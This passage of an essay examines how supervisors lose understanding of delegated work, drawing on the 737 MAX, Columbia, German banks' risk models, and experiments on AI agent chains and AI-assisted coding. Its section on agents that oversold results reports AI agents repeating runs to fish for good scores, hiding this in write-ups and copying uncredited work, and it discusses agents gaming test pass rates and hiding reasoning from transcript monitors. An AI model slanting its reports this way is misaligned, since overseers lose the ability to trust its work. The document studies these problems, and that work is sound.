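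Boeing designed the aircraft and also did much of the certification. The FAA had authorised a unit of about 1,500 people inside Boeing to approve documents and confirm compliance on its behalf. The FAA office that oversaw this unit had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, some of whom may have been new to the job. The office covered five Boeing aircraft programs, with two technical staff for each. Most aviation authorities delegate in this way, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review did not object to the extent of the delegation, provided that the authority stays closely involved.

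The FAA became less involved in certifying the 737 MAX as the project went on. At the start it let Boeing's unit accept about 40% of the certification plans, and it handed over more later. It initially kept the safety documents covering MCAS for its own review, but then delegated those as well.

Meanwhile, Boeing was changing MCAS, which it had first designed for unusual turns at high speed. Flight tests showed that the aircraft behaved unacceptably when it was close to stalling, so Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, where it acted much more aggressively. Boeing left this change out of the certification plans and some of the safety documents. To understand MCAS, FAA staff would have had to piece together information from several documents, many of them revised from papers for an older 737. The FAA received only a summary of the analysis of what might happen if MCAS failed. The assumptions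 behind the analysis stayed in Boeing's internal papers, and the summary arrived too late to affect the design.

Some FAA staff may have heard about MCAS in briefings, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that they could not have learned from the documents which signals it used or how far it could move the tail. MCAS was also removed from the draft of the pilots' manual during certification, so the FAA group that assessed pilots' training needs was not fully aware of it either. The FAA could still formally refuse a certificate, but real authority over MCAS had passed to Boeing.

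Concerns inside Boeing did not easily reach the FAA. Boeing employees who acted for the FAA were supposed to try to settle any concern inside the company first. They could speak to FAA engineers about certain technical questions, but they then had to send Boeing's unit a summary of the conversation. The reviewers found signs of undue pressure on these employees. The FAA had already found the same in its own interviews, so although it knew little about MCAS, it had a warning that its main source of information might be unreliable.

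The reviewers found that nobody, at Boeing or the FAA, had assessed the safety of MCAS as a complete function. Boeing relied on pilots to correct it if it misfired, without properly considering that the faulty sensor would be setting off other alarms at the same time. To check whether pilots could recover, Boeing used an error that built up over three seconds as the tail moved at 0.2 degrees a second, but MCAS could move it at 0.27 degrees a second. If no one at the lower levels has assessed the whole system, people at the top can't learn whether it is safe from a fuller report, so someone has to ask for that assessment to be done.

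The three seconds came from an old assumption about how fast pilots react, made when crews watched the autopilot constantly. The Joint Authorities Technical Review doubted that it still held, because autopilots have become so reliable that pilots may no longer watch them as closely. People who supervise AI agents that are nearly always right could also become less attentive.

### Cost, schedule and concealment

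Loss of understanding is one explanation of these accidents, but there are others, the most obvious being a shortage of money. Warwick, a journalist at FlightGlobal, reported the Columbia investigators' finding that the shuttle's budget and workforce shrank by 40% in the 1990s. John Logsdon, a member of the investigation board, told him that it had been a mistake to hand operations to a contractor and back off from safety oversight. After such deep cuts, NASA might have missed the danger even if it had kept all the work in-house.

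NASA was also working towards a deadline of February 2004 for launching a part of the International Space Station. In October 2002, three months before Columbia's last flight, a large piece of foam had come off in the same area and hit another part of the shuttle. NASA flew the next mission anyway and put off its deadline for dealing with the foam until after Columbia's flight. While Columbia was in orbit, Ham looked up the reasoning that had justified this and called it "lousy" in an email. She could judge the argument once she read it, and under a less demanding schedule she or somebody else might have read it sooner.

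The Challenger accident, which happened ten years before NASA moved to insight, is further evidence that a warning can fail without a loss of in-house capability. The night before the launch, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol recommended a delay during a telephone call with NASA, because they feared the effect of cold on the booster rockets' rubber seals. The call ended with a decision to launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found much the same pattern before both accidents, with schedule pressure, a weak safety organisation and a flaw that NASA had come to regard as normal because earlier flights had survived it.

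The US House of Representatives' inquiry into the 737 MAX put more emphasis on concealment. The majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote its report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), so the report represents one party's view. The committee's announcement, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), quotes the central conclusion, which blames faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, "a lack of transparency" among its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". JURIST's list of the main factors in the report includes production pressure and a culture of concealment. If Boeing's managers kept things from the FAA on purpose, the FAA's distance from the work does not fully explain its ignorance.

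These explanations partly depend on one another. NASA lost many of its experts through cost cutting, and it is easier to hide something from a regulator with two technical staff on a program than from one with twenty. So the useful question is whether a supervisor who understood the work better, but faced the same pressures, would have acted differently.

More knowledge would probably have helped in the case of the 737 MAX. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that the design would probably have become safer if the FAA had taken part in certifying MCAS. That can't be tested, but it is plausible, because comparing two sensors is a standard precaution that an experienced engineer would have looked for. The case of Columbia is less clear, because managers turned down photographs that would have informed them, and their own tile expert reassured them. Railtrack already knew that the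 rail that broke at Hatfield needed replacing, so knowing more about it would have made little difference, but better knowledge of the rest of the network would have greatly changed the months that followed.

The three accidents give uneven support to the premise that supervisors who stop doing the work lose the ability to judge it. NASA's staffing records and the Board's findings about who took over the monitoring support it most directly. The FAA had never designed airliners, so it could not have lost its judgement by ceasing to design them. It gave up the practice of examining the designs instead.

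### Hindsight and missing successes

Investigators know the outcome of the decisions they examine. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board had 13 members, more than 120 staff and help from some 400 NASA engineers. It worked for nearly seven months and examined over 30,000 documents, knowing throughout that the foam had been fatal. Ham's team had sixteen days and many other problems to handle. At its last meeting before the planned landing, it dealt with issues including a leaking water separator, an intercom fault and the weather.

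The Board was aware of this difficulty. After Challenger, the physicist Richard Feynman compared launching shuttles with known faults to playing Russian roulette. The Board replied that the comparison was possible only in hindsight, because a person playing Russian roulette knows the next shot may kill. NASA's managers saw foam come off on one flight and cause no trouble on the next few, and each decision to fly seemed correct at the time. Investigators can pick out the one email that mattered, but its recipients got it along with hundreds of unimportant ones.

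Inquiries also investigate failures and rarely look at successes. If supervisors lacked expertise in nine out of ten accidents, but also in nine out of ten similar projects that went well, we could not tell from those figures whether the lack of expertise caused the accidents. The shuttle flew 87 missions between the losses of Challenger and Columbia, and Columbia was lost more than six years after the new contract was signed. Delegated certification has an even better record. The Joint Authorities Technical Review notes that in the previous five years the world's airlines had averaged one fatal crash for every two and a half to three million flights.

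That record doesn't prove that thin supervision is safe. When the company doing the work is good, its supervisor seldom has anything to correct, so a supervisor who has lost the ability to correct it will look just as successful. This is probably why the cuts at NASA seemed harmless in 1996. But given that record, we can't use three accidents to estimate how often supervision through layers fails. They are better evidence of how it can fail, because we can trace the foam analysis from a crowded briefing to minutes that don't mention it.

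### Organisations that kept the knowledge

A fairer test would look at organisations that delegated dangerous work successfully. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board examined a few, including Naval Reactors, which is responsible for the nuclear propulsion of American warships. Those ships had by then run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Naval Reactors requires its contractors to put their technical recommendations in formal reports reviewed by other experts, and does not accept slides instead. It also records the reason for every technical requirement, which is the kind of knowledge that Naur thought programmers carry in their heads.

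Another was the Aerospace Corporation. The US Air Force buys its launches from contractors and pays this separate organisation, which has 2,200 technical staff and its own laboratories, to judge whether each rocket is ready. The corporation follows each launch from the first design requirements to the analysis of the flight. The Board reports a failure rate of 2.9% for rockets launched with these checks, compared with 14.6% in the commercial sector.

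The Board credits the corporation with significantly reducing engineering errors. The comparison can't show how much of the fivefold difference is due to the checks, because the Air Force may also have chosen more proven rockets or spent more on each one. The Board also chose these organisations because they had done well, which biases the sample just as studying only organisations that had accidents does. Still, they show that an organisation can contract out difficult work and remain able to judge it. People have also directly tested some methods for keeping individual supervisors close to the work.

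Research on aircraft engines suggests why a company might pay for knowledge it doesn't seem to need. In *Knowledge Specialization, Organizational Coupling, and the Boundaries of the Firm* (2001), Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt studied engine makers that bought in parts of their engines' control systems but kept engineers who understood those parts. They argued that such companies need to know more than they make, because the technologies in an engine advance at different speeds and a change to one part can affect the others in ways that nobody predicted. Even a supplier that knows its own part perfectly may not notice such an effect. The study covers a single industry and is about developing engines, not preventing accidents.

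The argument fits MCAS well. The danger came from how a sensor, software and a busy crew affected one another, and documents that dealt with them separately did not reveal it. The argument also fits AI agents if each writes or reviews only part of a system. Somebody still has to understand how the parts work together, which the engine makers paid people to do.

Such people are expensive, and it is hard to show what they achieve. NASA had begun cutting its shuttle budget by 1991, less than three years after the shuttle returned to flight following Challenger. One reason was a feeling that it had overreacted to the accident, and that so many layers of inspection had bloated the safety program.

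## Studies of how reports change on their way up

Columbia's managers heard the engineers' conclusion without most of the reasons to doubt it. In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon called this pattern uncertainty absorption. It occurs when someone draws a conclusion from a body of evidence and passes on the conclusion instead of the evidence. The next person can do little to judge the conclusion and must rely on whoever drew it. March and Simon saw this as a source of power for people close to the evidence, which fits Aghion and Tirole's later account of real authority.

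Suppose a reviewing agent breaks the payment program's connection to a simulated bank 40 times. The agent reports that the program charged the customer only once each time, but that it could not test a bank that responds slowly. The orchestrating agent shortens this to "retries tested, no faults found". The engineer reads that all tests pass.

All three statements are true. But if one broken connection in twenty led to a double charge, 40 trials would still show no double charges 13% of the time. An engineer who knew the number of trials could work this out and ask for more. Without that number, she can't tell a thorough check from a quick one. She also doesn't know that slow banks are a problem.

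Reports can get worse on their way up through loss, where both favourable and unfavourable details drop out, or through slant, where the news comes to sound better than it did at the start. If a report has ten favourable findings and ten unfavourable ones, a summary that keeps four of each has lost detail, while one that keeps seven favourable findings and one unfavourable one is slanted. Allowing a longer summary mainly helps to reduce loss.

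### Chains of retelling

Psychologists have studied how information is lost in retelling since Frederic Bartlett's *Remembering* (1932), which reported the chain experiments that Williamson drew on, a method Bartlett called serial reproduction. British readers who retold a Native American story, "The War of the Ghosts", made it shorter and more conventional, leaving out or replacing what was unfamiliar to them. *The Psychology of Rumor* (1947), by Gordon Allport and Leo Postman, reported experiments in which one person described a picture to another who couldn't see it, and that person passed the description on. About 70% of the details disappeared within five or six tellings.

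Researchers now run the same experiment on language models. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) found that texts drift towards particular end states as models pass them on, and that this tendency is stronger for some properties, such as toxicity, than for others, such as length. The most detailed results come from *Lost Before Translation* (2026), in which Ghafouri and Ferrara sent texts through chains of 100 AI agents. Each agent saw only the previous agent's message and an instruction to share its important parts with the next.

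One text was an invented 195-word news article about the city of Riverside's plan to spend $4.7 million renovating three libraries. Ghafouri and Ferrara marked 26 details in it and ran 100 chains. On average, 8.8 details survived, and most of the loss happened in the first 20 steps. The city's name always survived, and sums of money and quantities usually did. Percentages, quotations and hedged statements mostly vanished, and the hedges had a half-life of one step. By the end, the article was about 50 words long.

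The article also included a warning from a councillor, who expected the project to run over budget and pointed out that an earlier parks project had cost 40% more than planned. His warning was made up of a claim, a quotation, a hedge and a percentage, the kinds of detail that survived least often. A reader at the end of the chain would probably learn what the city planned to spend, but not why the councillor expected it to spend more. No agent had a reason to favour the project, so loss of detail alone can make a report look slanted.

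Ghafouri and Ferrara also wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, with the same facts but different degrees of confidence. The versions' confidence initially ranged from 2.4 to 7.2 on a scale from 0 to 10. After 100 steps, the agents had brought all of them close to 4.4. If a reviewing agent is nearly certain that the payment program will double-charge customers, its warning may therefore reach the engineer in the same tone as a guess.

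Ghafouri and Ferrara passed along texts that each contained two strong and two weak arguments about a policy. About 25% of the content of the strong arguments survived, compared with 14% for the weak ones. When each argument was passed along alone, the strong ones survived little or no better than the weak ones. This suggests that a reviewing agent with a serious concern and a smaller one should send them separately, though the experiment compared only eight arguments.

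The size of these losses depends heavily on the set-up. No working hierarchy has 100 layers, and the experiment used a single model, Gemini 3.0 Flash. The instruction to share "the important parts" also encouraged agents to leave things out. Other experimenters have varied such instructions. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) describes a rerun of an earlier telephone game without any instructions about accuracy, to observe the model's own tendencies. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), which mainly used chains of translation, reports that distortion grew with the length of the chain. It also reports that distortion was reduced by prompts telling the model to stay close to the original, and by a lower temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words.

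These remedies suit translation better than supervision. A translator should keep everything, but the engineer has layers because she can't read everything. She needs agents to shorten the reports while keeping particular details, such as the number of trials, the cases nobody tested and how sure each reviewer is. They must do this from the first step, because the last agent can't restore details it never received. When Ghafouri and Ferrara told a final agent to rewrite the message for a human reader, the number of surviving details barely changed, from 8.7 to 8.8.

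### Asking questions back

The most important difference between laboratory chains and working ones is that nobody in a laboratory chain can ask a question. A manager who reads "retries tested" can phone the tester and ask how many times. She may have other sources, or know the tester well enough to notice when he sounds worried. Working chains should therefore lose less information than Bartlett's.

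But a question helps only if the listener suspects that something is missing and the person who answers knows what it is. Columbia's managers asked about the damage several times and got reassuring answers. Teams of AI agents can ask questions too, and some recent experiments measure how much this helps.

In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) gave models lists of facts to look up, such as the publication years of books and the growth rates of economies. In one arrangement, a single agent searched the web itself. In the other, an orchestrating agent had to delegate the searches to other agents and received only their final answers. For older facts, which the models might already know, both arrangements averaged 77% correct. For facts too recent for the models to know, the single agent averaged 75% and the orchestrated team 66%. The largest drop was GPT-5's, from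 89% to 35% on recent growth rates. However, Qwen did better when it had to delegate in six of eight comparisons.

Information can be lost when an agent doesn't report a failed search. When a website blocked access, the single agent still answered 73% of the affected questions correctly, compared with 54% for teams that were required to delegate. The single agent could see that it had been blocked and try elsewhere. In one case, an orchestrating agent told another agent to use the World Bank's website, which blocked it. The second agent didn't report this, so the orchestrating agent kept sending requests that failed for the same reason. Part of the gap may have another cause, since the teams were blocked more often and the affected questions may have been harder.

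The orchestrating agents asked again, sometimes even when they already had the right answer. But each request went to an agent with no memory of the previous attempt, so it couldn't explain what had gone wrong. A manager who phones a colleague reaches the person who did the work, but an orchestrating agent gets the same benefit only if someone has designed the system to keep the earlier agent, or its notes, available.

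Errors also arose as tasks were passed down. GPT-5 was asked for the publication year of *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel, and told another agent to find the release date of a song with that title. The agent answered 2015, which was correct for the song. Finding the mistake required comparing the delegated question with the original one, because checking the answer against the agent's work would have shown no error.

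A natural remedy is to require agents to report what they could not do. *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026) describes a system in which an orchestrating agent sends up a summary, a statement of whether it resolved the question, and references to the evidence. If it runs out of time, it also lists the remaining gaps. This format would have given the engineer a chance to read about the slow bank. But when Stojanovska and colleagues told agents to report failed searches, the gains were limited. The recipient also has to use what it receives. *DynaFlow* (2026) examines a team of agents that failed on some difficult science questions, and describes how correct intermediate results could be lost or replaced by wrong ones during checking and the writing of the final answer.

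Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which agents could talk freely. Groups of four chose between two options, such as job candidates or properties. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and each decisive fact was known to only one agent. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups running Anthropic's Mythos 5 model chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running the other models. Anthropic compares this with human groups, whose members may never mention a fact that only they know, or may mention it and let it drop once the others agree. The Mythos 5 result shows that better models can largely overcome the problem. But the groups had no layers, so every agent could speak directly to those making the decision.

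### Reluctance to pass on bad news

People slant reports even when they have little at stake. Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser (1970) asked students to tell a fellow student about an important phone call that supposedly brought either good or bad news. Students with good news tended to mention that it was good, while those with bad news tended to say only that there had been a call and that the experimenter had the details. Rosen and Tesser named this reluctance the MUM effect, for keeping mum about undesirable messages.

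Bond and Anderson (1987) tested whether this reluctance comes from private discomfort or concern about appearances. Participants told someone the result of a test. They took about twice as long to announce a failure as a success when the recipient could see them, but the difference disappeared when the recipient couldn't. This suggests that people hesitate largely to look sympathetic. An AI agent writing a status report has no obvious equivalent motive, so these experiments are weak evidence about agents.

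At work, people can have stronger motives for changing a report. Snow, Keil and Wallace (2007) surveyed managers of software projects about the status reports they gave their superiors, and found bias in 60% of them. Two thirds of the biased reports made a project look better than it was and a third made it look worse, so a superior could not correct them simply by assuming that every project was a little worse than reported. These figures come from the managers' own accounts, and people may understate how often they mislead their superiors.

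### Banks that measured their own risk

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compares German banks' reports with what later happened. Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with their owners' money, called capital, which absorbs losses. From 2007, German banks could use their own models to help calculate how much capital they needed. A bank estimated the probability that each corporate borrower would default within a year, and a lower estimate meant it needed less capital. Supervisors approved the models, but the banks designed them and produced the estimates.

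Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in the study adopted this approach, and supervisors approved their models one group of loans at a time. So for several years the same banks reported default probabilities for two sets of loans, but the estimates affected their capital requirements for only one.

| Loans by the 45 banks, 2008–2012 | Estimates affect capital | Estimates don't affect capital |
|---|---|---|
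| Average reported probability of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The banks reported the first set of loans as safer, but those loans defaulted more often. Behn and colleagues calculate that if the banks had used the actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion (76%) more capital for these loans.

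Because the two sets might have included different kinds of companies, Behn and colleagues also looked at companies that borrowed from two banks at once, with one loan in each set. A company's chance of defaulting is the same whichever bank estimates it. But for the same company in the same year, the estimates that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower. The financial crisis doesn't explain the pattern either, because the banks underestimated defaults on the first set every year, including during the recovery.

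The underestimates were larger where a bank had more to gain, for instance because it had little spare capital. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans they reported as safer, which suggests that they knew those loans were risky. Behn and colleagues don't accuse the banks of fraud. They found no significant drop in the estimate when an existing loan moved to the new rules, but loans made after the reform showed a larger bias than loans made just before it. One possible explanation is that the models could include softer information, such as the quality of a company's management, and the banks now had less reason to include it when it was unfavourable.

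The approved models were better than the others at distinguishing borrowers that would default from those that wouldn't. But a model can rank borrowers well and still underestimate every borrower's probability of default, so evidence of a model's quality did not show that the probabilities were reported honestly.

The engineer is in the same position as the bank supervisors if the agents that write the payment program also write its tests and choose which results to report. If these agents score better when more tests pass, they might add many easy tests and few difficult ones, and she would then learn less from the pass rate than she did before anyone rewarded it. The bank supervisors could at least compare the estimates with actual defaults within a year. The engineer can count complaints about double charges, but a badly designed program may cause no visible trouble until someone has to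 change it.

### Agents that oversold their results

AI agents have produced slanted reports of their own research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave two models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours each of computing on specialised chips and asked them to invent a new technique for training AI models. Epoch compared their techniques with one from a recent human paper that neither model had seen. Fable 5's technique produced no improvement. The part of Sol's technique that counted under the test's rules achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, after adjusting for the extra time it took.

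The agents' write-ups gave a better impression. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a good score. If a useless technique's scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. A reader who sees only that score can't tell that it was the best of ten. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and for some of the measures, and Sol's didn't mention them. Both write-ups described their techniques in detail, although the techniques did little, and hardly acknowledged the earlier work behind them.

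According to Owen and Bye, the write-ups "weren't directly untrue". They were slanted by what the agents left out, like the reports of the inspector in Tirole's model, who sometimes hid proof but never forged it. Owen and Bye can't say how much of this was cheating and how much was confusion. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, had probably learned of the human technique in training. It based its own method on a partial copy of that technique without mentioning the original, though it had searched the provided code for the technique's name.

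The test shows that agents can oversell their work without the embarrassment or career worries that make people slant reports. It covered a few agents on one research task, so it can't show how often this happens. Epoch's researchers dealt with the problem by checking every result themselves, which a supervisor can't do for long without giving up the benefits of delegation.

### Remedies for slant

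A check that takes less work is to have more than one agent report on the same thing. Anthropic tested this with an agent that had to make decisions, such as choosing a route, from the reports of four scouts. One scout lied some of the time, and nobody warned the agent. Because the scouts' reports overlapped, a lie would sooner or later contradict an honest report. Anthropic found that as the lying increased, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while its Sonnet models fell to 62%.

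Overlapping reports expose false statements, but most statements in the write-ups from Epoch's test were true. A second agent would have contradicted them only if it had repeated the experiments or checked how many runs there had been. The number of runs was in the transcripts, which record an agent's reasoning and actions as it works. Fable 5 wrote there that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training).

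The banks' interest rates were also a more accurate record of risk than the probabilities they reported to their supervisors, because the rates had to cover the banks' losses. In both cases, those being supervised had made the more revealing record for their own use. That record may stop being revealing if it becomes part of the evaluation. A bank that knew its supervisor would calculate capital requirements from interest rates might lower its rates and charge higher fees instead. Similarly, an agent penalized for what it wrote in its transcripts might learn to write less there.

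The engineer could ask for a log of every test run, kept by software that the agents can't edit, and compare it with the results they chose to report. If the agents ran a test ten times and reported one success, she could see that something was wrong without understanding the code, but she would need to understand it to notice that nobody had tested what happens when the bank responds slowly.

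## Experiments on what people understand of work done with AI

The engineer can spot a missing test only if she understands a program she didn't write. Psychologists studied much the same problem in factories and cockpits long before AI agents existed. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the rest to a human operator, who has to watch a machine that nearly always works and take over when it fails. Failures tend to be the hardest cases, and the operator has had less practice than someone who does the job by hand every day. The operator gets even less practice with a more reliable machine, so Bainbridge thought the most successful automation might need the most spending on training.

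She described how an operator loses both skill, which fades with disuse, and knowledge of what the plant is doing at the time. Operators who ran a process by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for it, but an operator who responds to an alarm may have to act at once.

People who supervise AI agents can suffer both losses. An experienced engineer may never have understood the payment program, because agents wrote it. If she still has the general skill to judge such programs, she can read the code and work out how it behaves. If she has lost that skill too, reading the code won't help much, and she will need practice on many programs to regain the skill. The programming experiments mostly measure how well people understand a particular piece of work. The most direct evidence on fading skill comes from medicine.

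### Code that people wrote, prompted for or had never seen

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) describes an experiment at the University of Rostock with 35 students, academic staff and professional developers. Each participant got three small programming tasks, such as calculating an invoice from the customer type and order size. They did one task alone, did another with a chat model, and only read the description of the third. They believed the experiment was about code quality and efficiency.

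Once the code had passed its tests, the experimenter planted errors in it, for instance by turning a plus into a minus, and asked the participants to find them. They found 88.5% of the errors in code they had written alone, 80% in code they had produced with the chat model, and 66.9% in ready-made code for the task they had only read about. After adjustment for differences between participants and tasks, they took 32.5 seconds to find an error in their own code, 41.6 seconds in the code produced with the model, and 87.2 seconds in the ready-made code.

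People who prompted a model and fitted its answer into a program gained much of the understanding they would have gained by writing it. They took an estimated 22% less time to find each error in code they had written alone, but the data are compatible with anything from 1% to 38%. The model saved about ten minutes of programming per task and added only half a minute to the search for errors. However, participants also missed more of the errors when they had used the model, and the programs were very small. Some participants expected the difference to grow quickly with the size of the task.

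Memory explains part of the result. Participants said they had found 59.3% of the errors in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34.3% in the chat model's code. Someone can notice a changed sign without knowing why the calculation works, so finding errors in this test does not by itself show a working understanding of the code.

General skill seems to have mattered more than authorship. Participants who rated their programming skill one point higher on a five-point scale took 37% less time per error. This is only a correlation, and participants with more years of professional experience searched slightly more slowly. But it suggests that a skilled engineer can recover a good deal of understanding when she needs it, if she reads the code.

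Participants who kept more of the chat model's lines and pasted more of the task description into their prompts tended to take longer to find errors in its code. People also did not use the time they saved to check more. The test suite was available for both tasks, and 25 participants ran it on their own code and 27 on the model's code. One participant recalled thinking "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self."

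### Agents that write the code

The Rostock participants still had to move code from a chat window into their program. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested an agent that edits the program directly. They gave 54 computer science students up to 50 minutes to build a web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. Some students worked with the agent. The others had to write most of the code themselves, because their chatbot couldn't see it and offered only general examples of up to five lines. Afterwards the students answered 12 questions about their own code, seeing only the extracts included in the questions.

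| Question about the student's own code | Correct, agent users | Correct, chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in it? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent extracts is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74% | 75% |

A student who guessed would get half of the questions about the two extracts right, so the agent users barely recognised their own programs. Their lower scores on what the code was for are more worrying, because a supervisor needs to know its purpose. But the groups did equally well at predicting the effect of a change, which is a large part of working understanding. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the prediction questions may have been too easy, or that agent users understood how the website behaved without understanding its code.

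The students then had to extend their games, for example by adding a reset button, with only the limited chatbot to help. The two groups did about equally well. The agent users started with better code, since their first versions met more of the requirements. A statistical analysis suggests that this helped them about as much as their weaker understanding hurt them, though the experiment did not test the two effects separately. The agent users also had more code to remember, with main files averaging 125 lines, compared with 83 for the chatbot users.

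Balepur and colleagues had given every student a quiz on web programming beforehand. Among chatbot users, students with higher scores built better games. Among agent users, students with lower scores built games as good as those of the higher scorers, but understood their own games less well. A manager who sees only the finished work could not tell which of these agent users to ask when something goes wrong.

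Careful review may improve understanding. Agent users who accepted changes one file at a time averaged 78% on the comprehension questions, against 62% for those who accepted changes automatically. But only seven students reviewed file by file, and they had better quiz scores to begin with. Their average was still lower than the chatbot users'.

People who use agents may also look at the code less. In *The Vibe Paradox*, Schutz, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) recorded the screens of 11 students. Each student worked for 20 minutes with a chat assistant and 20 minutes with an agent, on their own project in one session and on an unfamiliar program in the other. The researchers divided the sessions into cycles, each running from one prompt to the next. Students read code in 29% of cycles with the agent and 73% with the chat assistant on their own projects, and in 34% and 62% on the unfamiliar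 program. With the agent, they more often checked the result by using the running application.

The tools account for some of this difference, because chat users had to open the files to make the changes themselves. Schutz and colleagues also did not test what anyone understood. Still, a running application shows only the cases that its user tries. The engineer could click through the payment program without seeing a double charge that happens only when the bank connection fails.

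The EEG readings suggested that students felt less invested in the work with the agent but had a higher mental load. If so, delegating the typing does not leave people with more attention for the design. But the readings for students using the agent on their own projects come from only three people, and the researchers did not test the EEG results for statistical significance.

Participants in these experiments dealt directly with the model or agent that wrote the code, so none of the experiments measures what people understand through two or more layers. The telephone experiments with language models used long chains, but they measured which details survived in the messages, not what a person at the end understood. Researchers could measure that understanding by giving one group the payment program's code, another the writing agent's report, and a third an orchestrating agent's summary of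 several reports, then asking everyone what would happen if a customer paid with two cards. The people with the summary might do worst, or they might do better than those with the code if the summary explained the design clearly.

### Learning with an assistant

Newcomers who use AI from the start may never acquire the judgement that supervisors are thought to lose when they stop doing the work. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied this with a randomised trial in which programmers learned to use a new library, a collection of ready-made code to build on. According to Anthropic's account of the trial, the participants were 52 mostly junior software engineers. They had 35 minutes to build two features with the library, and some had an AI assistant that could supply correct code on request. Everyone knew that a quiz would follow, and nobody had AI help in it.

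The engineers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who had worked without it. The gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

Their scores varied widely with how they had used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time, minutes |
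|---|---|---|---|
| Got code from it, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Started with a few questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |

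The two people with the highest average let the assistant write the code, as did the four who averaged 39%, but the two then asked questions about it, which added less than five minutes. This is encouraging for supervisors, who can't write everything themselves. But the result comes from only two people, and Anthropic cautions that the analysis does not show that the way people used the assistant caused their scores. Engineers who like to know how things work may ask more questions and also learn more anyway.

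The participants without AI ran into more errors, and Anthropic suspects that they learned to diagnose errors by fixing their own. Five of the Rostock participants similarly said that the mistakes they had made while programming showed them where to look for the planted ones. If this is right, an assistant that prevents mistakes also removes some of the practice that helps people recognise them later.

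According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), other learning experiments also repeatedly show that AI can improve people's immediate performance while leaving their later unaided ability unchanged or lower, and that the outcome depends heavily on how the interaction is designed. A company that chose supervisors by the quality of their AI-assisted work could therefore overestimate what they can do without AI.

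### Doctors who had grown used to AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it on some dates and not others.

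The researchers compared only examinations done without AI. In the roughly three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients.

This was an observational study with no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so something else may have caused the fall. The later patients were slightly younger and more often male, but the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the season or other differences between patients could still explain the fall. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed, from 0.062 to 0.063.

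Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They averaged almost 28 years' experience, and three months is a short time in which to forget how to recognise an adenoma. They were still using AI on other days, so they may have grown used to its prompts and looked less carefully without them. A doctor might recover from a lapse of attention within days, but would need retraining to regain a lost skill.

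*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) examines how doctors perform after they stop using AI. Thirteen Norwegian doctors carried out 5,013 colonoscopies before using AI, while using it and after giving it up. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3% of patients before using AI, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rates were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's rate afterwards differed significantly from its rate before. Pedersen and colleagues think that the Polish result may reflect a temporary effect that disappears when doctors stop using AI.

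The Norwegian trial's result is also uncertain. Its experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose skill. The margin of error for this group also allows for a fall to about 23%, which would be nearly as large as the fall in Poland. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that researchers need more studies to confirm the loss of skill, and that it has no established remedy.

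These doctors all kept examining patients themselves. An engineer who hands all her programming to agents gives up far more practice, so her skill could fade more than theirs even if the Norwegian result holds.

### Whether supervising AI wears out the supervisor

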